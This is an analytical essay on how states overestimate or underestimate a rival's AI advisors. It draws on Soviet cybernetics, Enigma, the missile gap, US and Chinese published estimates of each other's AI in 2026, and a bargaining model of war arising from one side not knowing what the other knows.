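The nearest precedent for judging a rival's AI advisors is the case of Soviet cybernetics. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, began in the 1940s. In the Soviet Union the term came to cover almost anything that involved computers or mathematical models, and supporters of cybernetics hoped to run the whole economy through a national network of computer centres. According to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), the Communist Party included cybernetics in its new programme in 1961, and the Soviet press began to call computers "machines of communism".

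The CIA set up a special branch to study the subject. On 15 October 1962 its head, John Ford, briefed Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk, but officials asked Ford for more, and two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position. He warned that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics and that the United States had nothing comparable.

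On 20 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He thought self-teaching computers might be managing whole groups of Soviet industries by 1970, and concluded that if America continued to neglect cybernetics, "we are finished". In November, the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have experts compare the two countries' efforts.

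Wiesner's panel met several times in 1963 and was not alarmed. Its leading economist, Kenneth Arrow, thought that Soviet mathematical planning did no more than American corporations were already doing collectively, and that nobody had found a good use for the mass of data the Soviets collected. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, also took part. He later recalled that the panel had dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story", even though a frightening verdict would have brought American AI researchers all the money they could use.

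The CIA kept looking, and in July 1964 it completed *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (CIA, 1964). The report came too late to have caused the alarm of 1962, but it covers almost exactly the subject of AI advisors. It describes research into machines that would help people make increasingly complex decisions. According to its preface, AI would help a relatively monolithic system such as the Soviet one if it greatly improved decisions in areas like the economy or "national strategic planning", but the field's potential was only dimly visible and nobody could yet evaluate it.

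The analysts relied mainly on Soviet publications available by 1 May 1964. They concluded that Soviet AI research was "about as advanced" as American work and would probably progress at least as fast. They expected significant theoretical achievements within five years and thought Soviet engineers could probably build whatever equipment the theories required.

Some of the CIA's evidence was technical. Soviet researchers had reported a reading machine that misread only 2 of 35,000 typed numbers, and a learning program that recognised all ten handwritten digits 85% of the time. The rest concerned effort and prestige. Eminent scientists were working in the field, about 1,000 specialists had attended a Moscow conference on its philosophy, and the authorities allowed unusually free debate, which the CIA took as a sign of how much the regime valued the research.

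The report acknowledged its weaknesses. American AI researchers had split into rival schools with no common standard for judging progress. An expert who found no Soviet work on his favourite method would conclude that the Soviets were behind, while his opponents would conclude that the Soviets had wisely avoided a dead end. In self-organising systems, which improve themselves with experience, the Soviets had been two to three years behind in 1961, but a significant part of their work had apparently never been published. The analysts also left out ordinary digital computers because they were studying only artificial intelligence research.

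That omission turned out to be important because the Soviet programme lacked computers. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 to design the national system, got its first computer in 1967. The machine was slow and unreliable, and the institute put it in a local school because it had no building of its own. The institute's first network linked two computers. All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

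CIA analysts meanwhile continued to describe a much grander project. In 1964 they reported that architects were already drawing up plans for the Moscow headquarters of the economic information system, and in 1965 they expected regional links between computer centres by 1967. In *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), they counted more than 100 previously unseen computer centres and judged that Soviet progress was accelerating, though they added that the national network was still at an early stage. Soviet scientists and officials tried repeatedly between 1959 and 1989 to build a nationwide computer network, and every attempt failed, as Peters recounts in *How Not to Network a Nation*.

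Baltic Worlds attributes the CIA's error mainly to American analysts mistaking what Soviet enthusiasts were campaigning for with what their government was doing. The enthusiasts were seeking support at home, so this was not a deception like Khrushchev's. Officials throughout the bureaucracy resisted computerised planning because it threatened their power, and they delayed it with repeated reviews. The defence ministry was building its own network but refused to share it.

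The 1964 report may have been right about Soviet research even though the networks failed. Soviet theorists may well have been as good as American ones, but the Soviet Union had too few computers to apply their work and a bureaucracy that resisted it. An analyst who judged Soviet machine advice by Soviet research papers would have rated it much too highly.

### Enigma

Other pressures push estimates down. During the Second World War, German forces enciphered their radio messages with Enigma, a machine with more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter, but the Allies read many of the messages. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* cites a November 1944 report that British codebreakers were breaking 77% of the German air force's traffic, though only 18% of the army's. The codebreaking improved what Allied commanders knew, as a good AI advisor would, without adding ships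 or aircraft, and the Germans underrated it for years.

After Germany conquered Poland in 1939, its codebreakers found proof, including deciphered German messages, that the Poles had been reading Enigma for several years. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an American intelligence study of what the Germans knew, they examined the machine again and found a weakness in the way operators sent the setting for each message. They corrected it in 1940 and increased the number of plugged connections that scrambled the letters, but they did not believe that anyone had solved Enigma outright.

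They correctly saw that attacking the weakness would require either a special deciphering machine or a very long operation with punched-card equipment, but they doubted that the Poles had built or run anything so ambitious. The Poles had in fact built such machines. Captured documents also suggested that young Polish mathematics students had done the work, and Meyer suspects that senior German cryptographers were reluctant to believe that a few students had succeeded where experienced Germans could not. Some of those judging the evidence had a personal stake. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst, had helped to develop the machine's plugged connections. He thought that the Poles might occasionally have read a message under favourable conditions but doubted that they had read whole series of messages.

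The Germans were told that Enigma messages could be read, but no captured Pole explained the method, so they kept judging the machine's security by the attacks they already knew. A state could make the same mistake if it tested its own AI advisors on a problem, saw them fail and assumed that a rival's would fail too.

More warnings came in 1943. A prisoner spoke of a very large Anglo-American installation of punched-card equipment, and nobody followed it up. In August an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. German military intelligence considered this agent its best source in Washington. At about the same time, the German navy noticed that Allied forces were turning up where its U-boats had arranged to meet.

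The Germans did more in response to the agent's warning than the "little action" described in *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book. Meyer lists many changes to the machine and its procedures, some of which made the Allies' work much harder, and by 1944 users were under orders not to send secret information or operational orders by Enigma. The navy even conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but it blamed captured or betrayed keys (the machine's current settings). German officials could accept that secrets were leaking, but not that the Allies were good enough at mathematics and engineering to read the cipher regularly.

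*Search for Security*, a study of the German navy's investigations into its cipher security, finds that investigators blamed the navy's losses on Allied agents and, most of all, on superior Allied radar. Because these officials overrated Allied radar, they continued to underrate Allied codebreaking.

The Allies worked hard to hide that they had broken Enigma. Commanders could act on deciphered messages only if a second source, such as a prisoner or a radio bearing, could explain how they knew. The Allies stayed silent long after the war. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of German naval codebreaking, argued that Enigma must have been secure because the Allies would have boasted about breaking it. He treated their silence as evidence that they had failed, although they were silent to protect the secret. The British government confirmed in 1974 that the Allies had broken Enigma.

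### When to expect each error

The three cases differ most in the consequences of admitting that the rival was strong. The US Air Force could use a strong rival as a reason to buy more missiles. The German cryptographers would have had to accept that their own machine had failed and that much of the armed forces' communications needed replacing. In the terms of the earlier table, overestimating the enemy was the more harmful mistake for them, so they had reason to report an estimate from the low end of the range they thought plausible.

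| | Missile gap | Soviet cybernetics | Enigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other side revealed | Boasts about mass production | Enthusiasts' plans for a computerised economy | As little as possible |
| Who had an interest in the estimate | The Air Force and missile makers, in a high one | AI researchers, in a high one | The cipher's designers, in a low one |
| What analysts lacked | Photographs of most of the country | Evidence of working systems | Any demonstration of the method |
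| Error | Too high | Too high | Too low |

Observers are most likely to overestimate a rival's capability when the rival advertises it, when the organisation making the estimate gains money or influence from a threat, and when nobody can prove that the capability is absent. They are most likely to underestimate it when the rival benefits from secrecy, when admitting the rival's success would embarrass them, and when something else could explain the results. Contempt for the rival can also lower estimates.

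An AI advisor meets both sets of conditions. Companies advertise their models, and armed forces can use a rival's models to justify their own budgets, so analysts will tend to overrate the software. The secret data behind the advice and the leader's willingness to listen are much easier to hide than the software, and a state that despises its rival's political system will readily assume that no one there dares to give honest advice. A state could overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's decisions, much as the German navy overrated Allied radar and underrated Allied codebreaking. Whether its overall estimate was too high or too low would depend on which part its analysts considered more important.

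Poor verification makes both overestimates and underestimates larger. Suppose the two states' advisors are equally good, but each state's estimate of the gap between them has a standard deviation of 12 months. If analysts on both sides fear the embarrassment of overestimating the rival more than they fear being surprised by it, they might report the 20th percentile of their estimates. Each government would then hear that its rival is about 10 months behind. The two governments would disagree by about 20 months about who is ahead, and if the advisors matter much in war, that disagreement could leave no settlement that both prefer to fighting. If analysts on both sides feared surprise more and reported the 80th percentile, each government would think itself about 10 months behind and would bargain more cautiously.

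### The estimates that nobody remembers

Historians study the missile gap and Enigma because the estimates were badly wrong. They write few books about accurate estimates, so anyone who relies on famous cases will overestimate how often analysts fail, and may also misjudge whether they tend to err too high or too low. An overestimate usually comes to light once satellites or archives show that the weapons were never there, but an underestimate of a well-kept secret may come to light only if whoever kept the secret reveals it. If the British had never revealed that they broke Enigma, Bonatz's account might still be accepted.

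A partial remedy is to count every forecast in a series, not just the notorious ones. The estimates of February 1960 and June 1961, as Bird and Bird reproduce them, contain 20 forecasts of Soviet launchers between mid-1960 and mid-1963, counting the dissenting agencies' figures separately. Nineteen were too high, and the other, the Army and Navy's forecast of "a few" for mid-1961, was right. Analysts with sound beliefs who always reported their 80th percentile would be too high about 16 times in 20, so the record looks much as the theory predicts. But it is weak evidence, because most of the forecasts shared the same false assumption about the SS-6, so their errors were largely not independent.

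Comparisons within a single case are more useful, because the case's fame cannot bring in one side of the comparison and leave out the other. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts advised the CIA on the SS-6. They correctly put its weight at about 500,000 pounds and its warhead at 6,000 pounds, but put its thrust at 750,000 pounds when the true figure was a million. CIA analysts also correctly identified the institute that built the missiles and the plant that developed the engines. Radar and intercepted radio signals had given them something to measure. These little-remembered successes came from the same agencies and the same months as a launcher forecast that was wrong by a factor of 35.

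This supports the idea that the size of an error depends on verification. The evidence about its direction is weaker. The rival services' forecasts in 1960 fit their budget interests, but Simon and his colleagues on the cybernetics panel had as much to gain from alarm as the Air Force did and reported that there was nothing to fear. Three cases also can't show whether overestimates are more common than underestimates. To find out, someone would have to collect all of an intelligence agency's estimates about a rival over several decades, including the unremarkable ones that turned out to be right, and many of those are still secret.

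## What American and Chinese analysts believe about each other's AI

Governments keep their assessments of a rival's AI secret, so outsiders rely on what analysts, officers and academics publish. Several studies of Chinese military journals describe what Chinese experts think of American AI. The evidence about American beliefs about Chinese AI is more scattered, and comes from congressional testimony, press reports and official tests of Chinese models. Nearly all the evidence on both sides is about models or military AI in general, and very little is about AI advisors.

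### Chinese journals on American military AI

In *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, CSET examined 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. These experts tended to overestimate American military AI, and some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment and AI weapons. CSET compared their fears to the missile gap. Chinese experts often cited the American lead as a reason to spend more on AI at home, much as the US Air Force had cited Soviet missiles to justify more spending.

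CSET judged these estimates too high by comparing them with open reporting on American programmes. That standard is sensible but imperfect, because if the United States was keeping good systems secret, the Chinese experts were closer to the truth than they seemed.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, analyses 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022, all those in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Ninety of them mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The articles' writers admired American AI and mostly wrote about catching up with it. Some thought that China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use. The first article, published by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, was about decision-support systems.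 Qian saw how quickly the Americans were developing them and urged China to "have some sense of urgency".

People who write articles with such titles are usually enthusiasts. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 against reforming the army on the basis of a vague idea of what AI can do, but few of the others were as cautious.

For *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, defence industry researchers 16, and academics at other universities 12. Many worried that the PLA was behind the American military. They complained about poor data, sensors and testing, and some did not trust AI systems enough to use them in war.

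Bresnick's method probably makes the experts look more pessimistic than they were. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss problems, and also counted a recommendation to develop some technology as evidence that the PLA lacked it, reasoning that openly criticising the army can damage an author's career. By most measures America was ahead, so believing that it was ahead was not a misperception. Only CSET's earlier study shows that Chinese experts overestimated the lead.

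### AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go. A year later it beat China's Ke Jie. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes how the PLA held high-level seminars about the first match. PLA strategists believed the match had shown that AI could do the kind of complex analysis and planning that war requires, and that it might become integral to command decisions.

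The most cited and most downloaded article in the Lancaster sample is about AlphaGo's military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University co-wrote it. In another article, Hu wrote that an army could catch up late in machinery and gradually in information technology, but that in AI "we may never catch up, because war may not give you time".

Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, tried to measure AlphaGo's effect using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used synthetic control, which combines several comparison series to track the series of interest before an event, then treats any later difference as the event's effect. Xiao found that PLA publications on military AI increased significantly after AlphaGo. But the method cannot easily separate the effects of events that happen close together, and the White House also published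 two reports on AI in 2016. The Lancaster study shows that many Chinese strategists took those reports as a sign that America was making AI a national strategy.

Xiao also found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites this as an example of how a rival might wrongly believe that the US government and American AI companies are closely linked. In this case the link was weak, because AlphaGo was not a military project and Google restricted military uses of its AI until 2025. When Google loosened those restrictions, an official PLA social media account strongly criticised the decision, and the PLA warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

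The PLA's strategists overrated the United States because they assumed that a company's skill in AI was also the government's, and that skill at Go would carry over to war. Even a government that owned AlphaGo would not have had a good military advisor. In Go the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can improve by playing itself any number of times, whereas a general has none of these advantages.

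American analysts leap from what Chinese companies have built to what the Chinese government can do. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Anyone who takes this literally will count every good model from Alibaba or Moonshot as a capability of the Chinese government. Beijing probably can direct its companies more easily than Washington can, so this inference is safer than the same inference about the United States. But the PLA would still have to supply the secret data and train officers to use the model, and PLA researchers write that it struggles with both.

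The Chinese reading of AlphaGo would be less mistaken today. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon shows that an American company's skill is still not automatically available to its government.

### Chinese writing since 2024

More recent Chinese articles are more practical. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Most were about using AI to find and strike targets faster or to improve logistics. The Chinese writers worried that the PLA had too little real-world data and that its commanders did not understand AI well enough. Some warned that AI could trap officers in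 "information cocoons", where they overlook any explanation the system does not offer, or that an enemy could deceive the AI with fake signals and videos.

Where these articles discuss an opponent's AI, they mostly cover drones, radar, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, a standard topic in Western work. The articles therefore show much about how the PLA rates its own AI but hardly anything about how it rates the advice American leaders receive.

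In the *PLA Daily* article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) came closer to that question by asking whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with humans, would make war disappear. Hu Xiaofeng, the major general who wrote about AlphaGo, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu began with the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars result from mistaken assessments of strength or will, and accepted that AGI could prevent many such mistakes.

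But Rong and Hu also expected AGI to create new uncertainty. Its behaviour is unpredictable and hard to explain, and nobody has practical experience of it in war, so they feared that armies would face a thicker "artificial intelligence fog". Precise forecasts might also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. They added that the lack of experience makes it easy to overestimate what an adversary can do, the same error CSET found in earlier Chinese articles. This warning is close to the objection that AI advisors could become a new subject of misperception, although Rong and Hu had weapons in mind as much as advice.

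This was a single article on page 7 of the newspaper, in a long-running column on future warfare. Its English translator found no follow-up in later PLA writing, so it may not represent a common view.

Other Chinese writers are much less impressed by the United States. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble and describes the American pursuit of superhuman AI as something like a religious quest. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) reported that the gap between the two countries' top models had fallen to about 3%. Some of the apparent shift from Chinese anxiety to confidence may only reflect who was writing and for whom, because specialist journals and an English-language state newspaper have different purposes.

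### American estimates of the gap

American estimates of Chinese AI are usually a single figure for how far China's best models trail the best American ones. Some measure the gap in months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gave the usual view of Western experts, and AEI, a Washington think tank, reported an estimate given at a congressional hearing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covered tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The newest figure is from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Other estimates compare scores at a given moment. These include Stanford University's AI Index, summarised by The Next Web (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

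| Date in 2026 | Origin | Basis | How far China trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford's AI Index | Users' preferences between models' answers | 1,464 points against 1,503 |
| May | CAISI | Tests in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and reasoning | About 8 months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | Model performance | 6% |
| Hearing in 2026 | Witness quoted by AEI | General opinion | About 7 months |
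| September | Experts cited by Volz and Metz | General opinion | Around 6 months |
| October | China Daily | Model performance | Around 3% |
| November | Ahmed | News analysis | Up to 9 months |

China looks nearly level in the scores and clearly behind in the estimates in months, but both can be right. If the best models' scores rise by 5% a year, a model that scores 3% lower is about seven months behind. On Stanford's measure, a difference of 39 points means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Users would barely notice that difference in a single conversation, but a developer could still need months to close it.

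Developers' own figures are less reliable. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model up to that point, but found that it did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. An American analyst who relied on that report would have overrated the model.

American and Chinese observers agree more about the causes of the gap. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan attributed it partly to a shortage of computing power. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. This explanation is more likely to be true because a Chinese developer and American analysts both give it, although a developer who wants more chips has a reason to emphasise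 the shortage.

None of these figures measures the quality of military advice. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief argued that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to use. CNAS argues that the rankings make Americans complacent when the U.S. lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and that analysts should instead ask what Chinese systems can already do.

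Analysts also disagree about what China is trying to build. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argued that Beijing wants AGI and that those who describe its policy as merely practical misunderstand it. The translator of Rong and Hu's article disputes this because the Chinese term Johnson relied on can also mean "general-purpose AI", and much of the evidence fits that meaning better. Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation AGI.

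### DeepSeek and distillation

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised many Americans. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. The newspaper called DeepSeek's emergence a "jarring moment" for officials and industry leaders. The Next Web reported that by February, R1 had briefly matched the top American model.

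OpenAI's estimate was arguably quite good. It had released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and R1 followed about four months later. Officials who heard that America was ahead may not have considered how short a four-month lead is. American Affairs blames complacency and a persistent myth that Chinese companies can copy but not innovate. It adds that commentators then overstated DeepSeek's technical advances. If so, many Americans went from underrating China to overrating it within a few weeks. Analysts could make the same mistake about a rival's AI advisors after a single striking success.

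The argument about copying is now about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three American security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), one American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

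If the American official is right, Chinese developers are less capable than their models make them appear, and the gap should widen if American companies stop the copying. Ahmed's figure of up to nine months comes from a report on such a crackdown. But how a model got its ability makes little difference to the quality of its advice in a crisis next month, so an American leader who dismissed a Chinese AI advisor as a copy could badly underrate it.

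### Whether Chinese leaders hear honest advice

Another argument is that Chinese models are good but China's leaders will not get good advice from them, because the political system punishes bad news. One version is Haver's concern about military models that conform with party ideology. CNAS reports that Chinese models align more closely with that ideology with each release.

How much ideological training affects a model's advice depends on the question. A model that repeats the official line on Taiwan's history could still calculate how many ships would survive a crossing. But if its makers had trained it to assume that most Taiwanese want unification, it might do much worse at predicting whether they would resist. Forecasts of an opponent's will to fight are among the most important an AI advisor could provide, and probably the most easily distorted by ideology.

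It is unclear whether the PLA wants such conformity in its own models. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", although other parts of the Chinese government have introduced rules that penalise AI output for defaming the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems are already reliable in this sense. Or the PLA may discuss the subject only in private.

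The journals offer some evidence that bad news can circulate in the PLA. PLA authors complain in print about scarce data and unprepared commanders. The PLA has a standard phrase, the "five incapables", for officers who struggle with basic parts of command such as judging a situation or making operational decisions independently. But criticising officers in general is safer than telling Xi Jinping that one of his plans will fail. Bresnick warns that self-censorship may shape even the technical journals, and that it may increase as the political system tightens.

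An AI advisor could in principle tell a leader what frightened subordinates would not, because the leader can question it directly and it has no career to protect, but the people who train it and choose its data still have careers to protect. The problem also exists in the United States, where senators attacked Allen Dulles in 1960 for a forecast that was not alarming enough. The claim that Chinese leaders will not hear honest advice is plausible, but American analysts should be wary of it because, like German cryptographers' faith in Enigma, it is a comforting belief that nobody on their side can check.

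### Which way the errors run

Around 2020, each side seems to have overrated the other. Chinese experts were exaggerating American military AI, while prominent Americans were announcing that China had already won. The Lancaster study cites several such claims from 2019 to 2021, including one by the Pentagon's former software chief. These claims were too pessimistic, at least about models, since most estimates still had the United States ahead in 2026. The clearest case of Americans underestimating China is their surprise at DeepSeek, which also concerned a company's model.

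Some of these published views may not be sincere. Chinese researchers who want funding benefit from praising American systems, while a state newspaper has reason to report that China has nearly caught up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has argued that the story of a Chinese race to AGI serves the interests of Western companies. Bresnick considers deliberate deception unlikely in Chinese-language journals because their readers are mainly other Chinese experts. That readership makes an attempt to fool foreigners less likely, but the writers could still have exaggerated to impress their superiors.

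The PLA's increased output on AI after AlphaGo suggests that its researchers took the American lead seriously, and the Lancaster study argues that American fears of losing the race helped motivate the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports. These reactions are good evidence that the beliefs behind them are sincere, because actions are harder to fake than opinions, but they don't show whether the beliefs are accurate.

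Nobody can check beliefs about a rival's AI advisors against a known answer. CSET could compare Chinese claims about American weapons with public reporting, and CAISI could test DeepSeek's model directly. But to check an estimate of a rival's advisors, someone would need to know how much the advice had improved its leaders' decisions, which the leaders themselves may not know. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from CSET's earlier study, in which Chinese experts listed American decision-support and training software among the developments that might overwhelm China's defences or leave it less time to respond to an attack. Their worry does not show how good they thought the software's advice was, or whether they expected American commanders to follow it.

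## How doubt about what the rival knows can lead to war

Two states can fight because they disagree about who would win, as when A thinks B's leaders are badly advised and B does not. They can also fight when they agree, if one of them does not realise it. Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* models how this happens between rational states. In the model, war comes from second-order uncertainty, which is A's doubt about what B knows. Hidden AI advisors would create this kind of doubt.

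### Chadefaux's model

Two states, A and B, dispute a territory of size 1. A is either weak, with a low probability *p*<sub>w</sub> of winning a war, or strong, with a high probability *p*<sub>s</sub>. A knows its own type but not whether B has found it out. A demands a share of the territory, and B either accepts or fights. War reduces each side's payoff by *c*.

Chadefaux assumes that *p*<sub>s</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>w</sub> + 2*c*. A strong A can get *p*<sub>s</sub> − *c* by fighting, and a B that knows A is weak will concede at most *p*<sub>w</sub> + *c*. The assumption means that the first amount exceeds the second, so no single demand is acceptable to both a strong A and a B that knows A is weak.

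Suppose a weak A would win a war with probability 0.3 and a strong A with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If B knows that A is weak, it will concede up to 0.4. A strong A can expect 0.6 from fighting, so it will not ask for less. In Chadefaux's model, A can demand any share, but limiting A to demands of 0.4 or 0.6 simplifies the arithmetic. A weak A that demands 0.6 is bluffing.

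| Situation | Probability | B's estimate of A's chance of winning | B's response to a demand for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is weak and B knows | 0.1 | 0.3 | Fights |
| A is weak and B does not know | 0.2 | 0.57 | Accepts |
| A is strong and B does not know | 0.4 | 0.57 | Accepts |
| A is strong and B knows | 0.3 | 0.7 | Accepts |

When A is weak, it cannot tell the first two situations apart, and when B is ignorant, it cannot tell the middle two apart. A is weak in one out of three cases where B is ignorant, so an ignorant B puts A's chance of winning at about 0.57. It then expects about 0.33 from war and 0.4 from accepting the demand, so it accepts. If B knows that A is weak, it expects 0.6 from war and fights.

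The weak A has to choose without knowing which B it faces. If it demands 0.4, B accepts and A gets 0.4 for certain. If it bluffs, it gets 0.6 two times in three, but one time in three B knows the truth and A ends up in a war worth 0.2 to it. Bluffing yields 0.47 on average, so a rational A bluffs. War therefore breaks out with probability one in three when A is weak, and 0.1 overall.

This outcome depends on two conditions. A must think it sufficiently unlikely that B knows, and an ignorant B must think it sufficiently unlikely that A is weak. Let *d* be the probability that B has detected A's weakness. Bluffing beats honesty when

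(1 − *d*)(*p*<sub>s</sub> − *c*) + *d*(*p*<sub>w</sub> − *c*) > *p*<sub>w</sub> + *c*

which simplifies to

*d* < 1 − 2*c*/(*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub>)

In the example the right-hand side is 0.5, so a weak A gains from bluffing only if it thinks the chance of detection is below one half. By similar algebra, an ignorant B gives in if it thinks the chance that A is weak is at most 2*c*/(*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub>), which is also 0.5 here. If B thought that chance was higher, a weak A would bluff only some of the time, and some risk of war would remain.

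If A could demand any share, the numbers would change but the risk of war would remain. A strong A might risk demanding 0.8, for example, which B would concede if it knew A's strength. Peace would be certain only if a weak A never demanded more than 0.4 and a strong A always got at least 0.6. But a weak A that faced only a one-in-three chance of detection would then make the same demand as a strong one.

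When war breaks out, A and B agree on the facts. Both know that A is weak and would win with probability 0.3, and both would prefer any settlement between 0.2 and 0.4 to war. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, A's weakness is mutual knowledge (each of them knows it) but not common knowledge, because A does not know that B knows. A demands too much because it hopes B is unaware of this weakness, and B fights because it knows A is weak.

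### When B's AI advisor sees through the bluff

In Chadefaux's model, which is not about AI, "B knows" can be read as "B's AI advisor has seen through A's bluff and B's leaders believe it". The probability *d* then measures one part of advisor quality, which A has to estimate from outside. It depends on whether the advisor detects the bluff and whether the leaders heed the warning. If the advisor would detect the bluff 80% of the time and the leaders would heed the warning half the time, *d* is 0.4 and bluffing is worthwhile for A. If the leaders always listen, *d* is 0.8 and bluffing is a serious mistake. An American government convinced that Chinese leaders never hear honest advice could correctly estimate the advisor's detection rate and still misjudge the risk.

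| Actual chance of detection | A's estimate | What a weak A demands | What it gets on average | Chance of war if A is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 | None |

A state that underestimates its rival's advisor bluffs when it shouldn't and has its bluff called, while one that overestimates the advisor concedes more than it had to. In the second row, a weak A settles for 0.4 when bluffing would have brought it 0.52 on average, but its mistake also removes a one-in-five chance of war.

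The effect of a better advisor for B on the risk of war depends on whether A notices the improvement. Even when A's estimates are accurate, raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.33 makes war more likely, because A still bluffs and B catches it more often. Once the chance passes 0.5, a well-informed A stops bluffing and the danger disappears. But if A still believes the chance is 0.33, every improvement makes war more likely, so the risk in this example is greatest when B's advisor is excellent and A underestimates it.

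An advisor can also report a bluff when there is none. Suppose B's advisor still catches a weak A one time in three, but also mistakes a strong A for a weak one 5% of the time. A is strong with probability 0.7, so false alarms add 0.035 to the 0.1 chance of war. B would still be right to act on the warnings, since about three in four would be correct. After B refused, a strong A could not tell whether B's advisor had made a mistake or B was more confident than A expected.

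These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a real advisor catches a bluff. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If A's strength makes little difference to its chance of winning, or war would be very damaging, A will not bluff even against a rival with poor advisors.

### Iraq in 2003

The 2003 Iraq war may be an example of a weak state misjudging what its opponent knew. Iraq was militarily weak and no longer had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but Saddam Hussein's government had left some doubt about this, partly to deter Iran. Like a weak A, it did not know how much its opponent had worked out.

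The case only partly fits the model. American planners correctly expected to defeat the Iraqi army quickly, and Saddam seems to have underestimated their confidence and their willingness to march on Baghdad. But Washington had not seen through Iraq's ambiguity about the weapons. It said Iraq still had them and gave that as a main reason for the invasion. Saddam may also have been unable to make a concession that Washington would have trusted, in which case knowing what the Americans knew would not have saved him.

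The war does show that a bluff can have two audiences. Iraq had reason to look dangerous to Iran and harmless to the United States, but could not easily do both. A state facing several rivals with AI advisors of different quality would have the same problem, because a bluff that fools the rival with the worst advisors may provoke the one with the best.

### Why B cannot simply say that it knows

Chadefaux finds in an online appendix that the chance of war stays the same when B can send any message it likes before A makes its demand. So even if war comes from A not knowing that B knows, B can't make it less likely by telling A.

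Suppose a message such as "our analysts know you are weak" made A more likely to demand only 0.4. If B knew the truth, it would send the message to avoid a war. But B would also send it if it didn't know, because it would rather concede 0.4 than 0.6. A would receive the message either way, and so would learn nothing from it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the sender loses nothing by sending them and nobody can check them.

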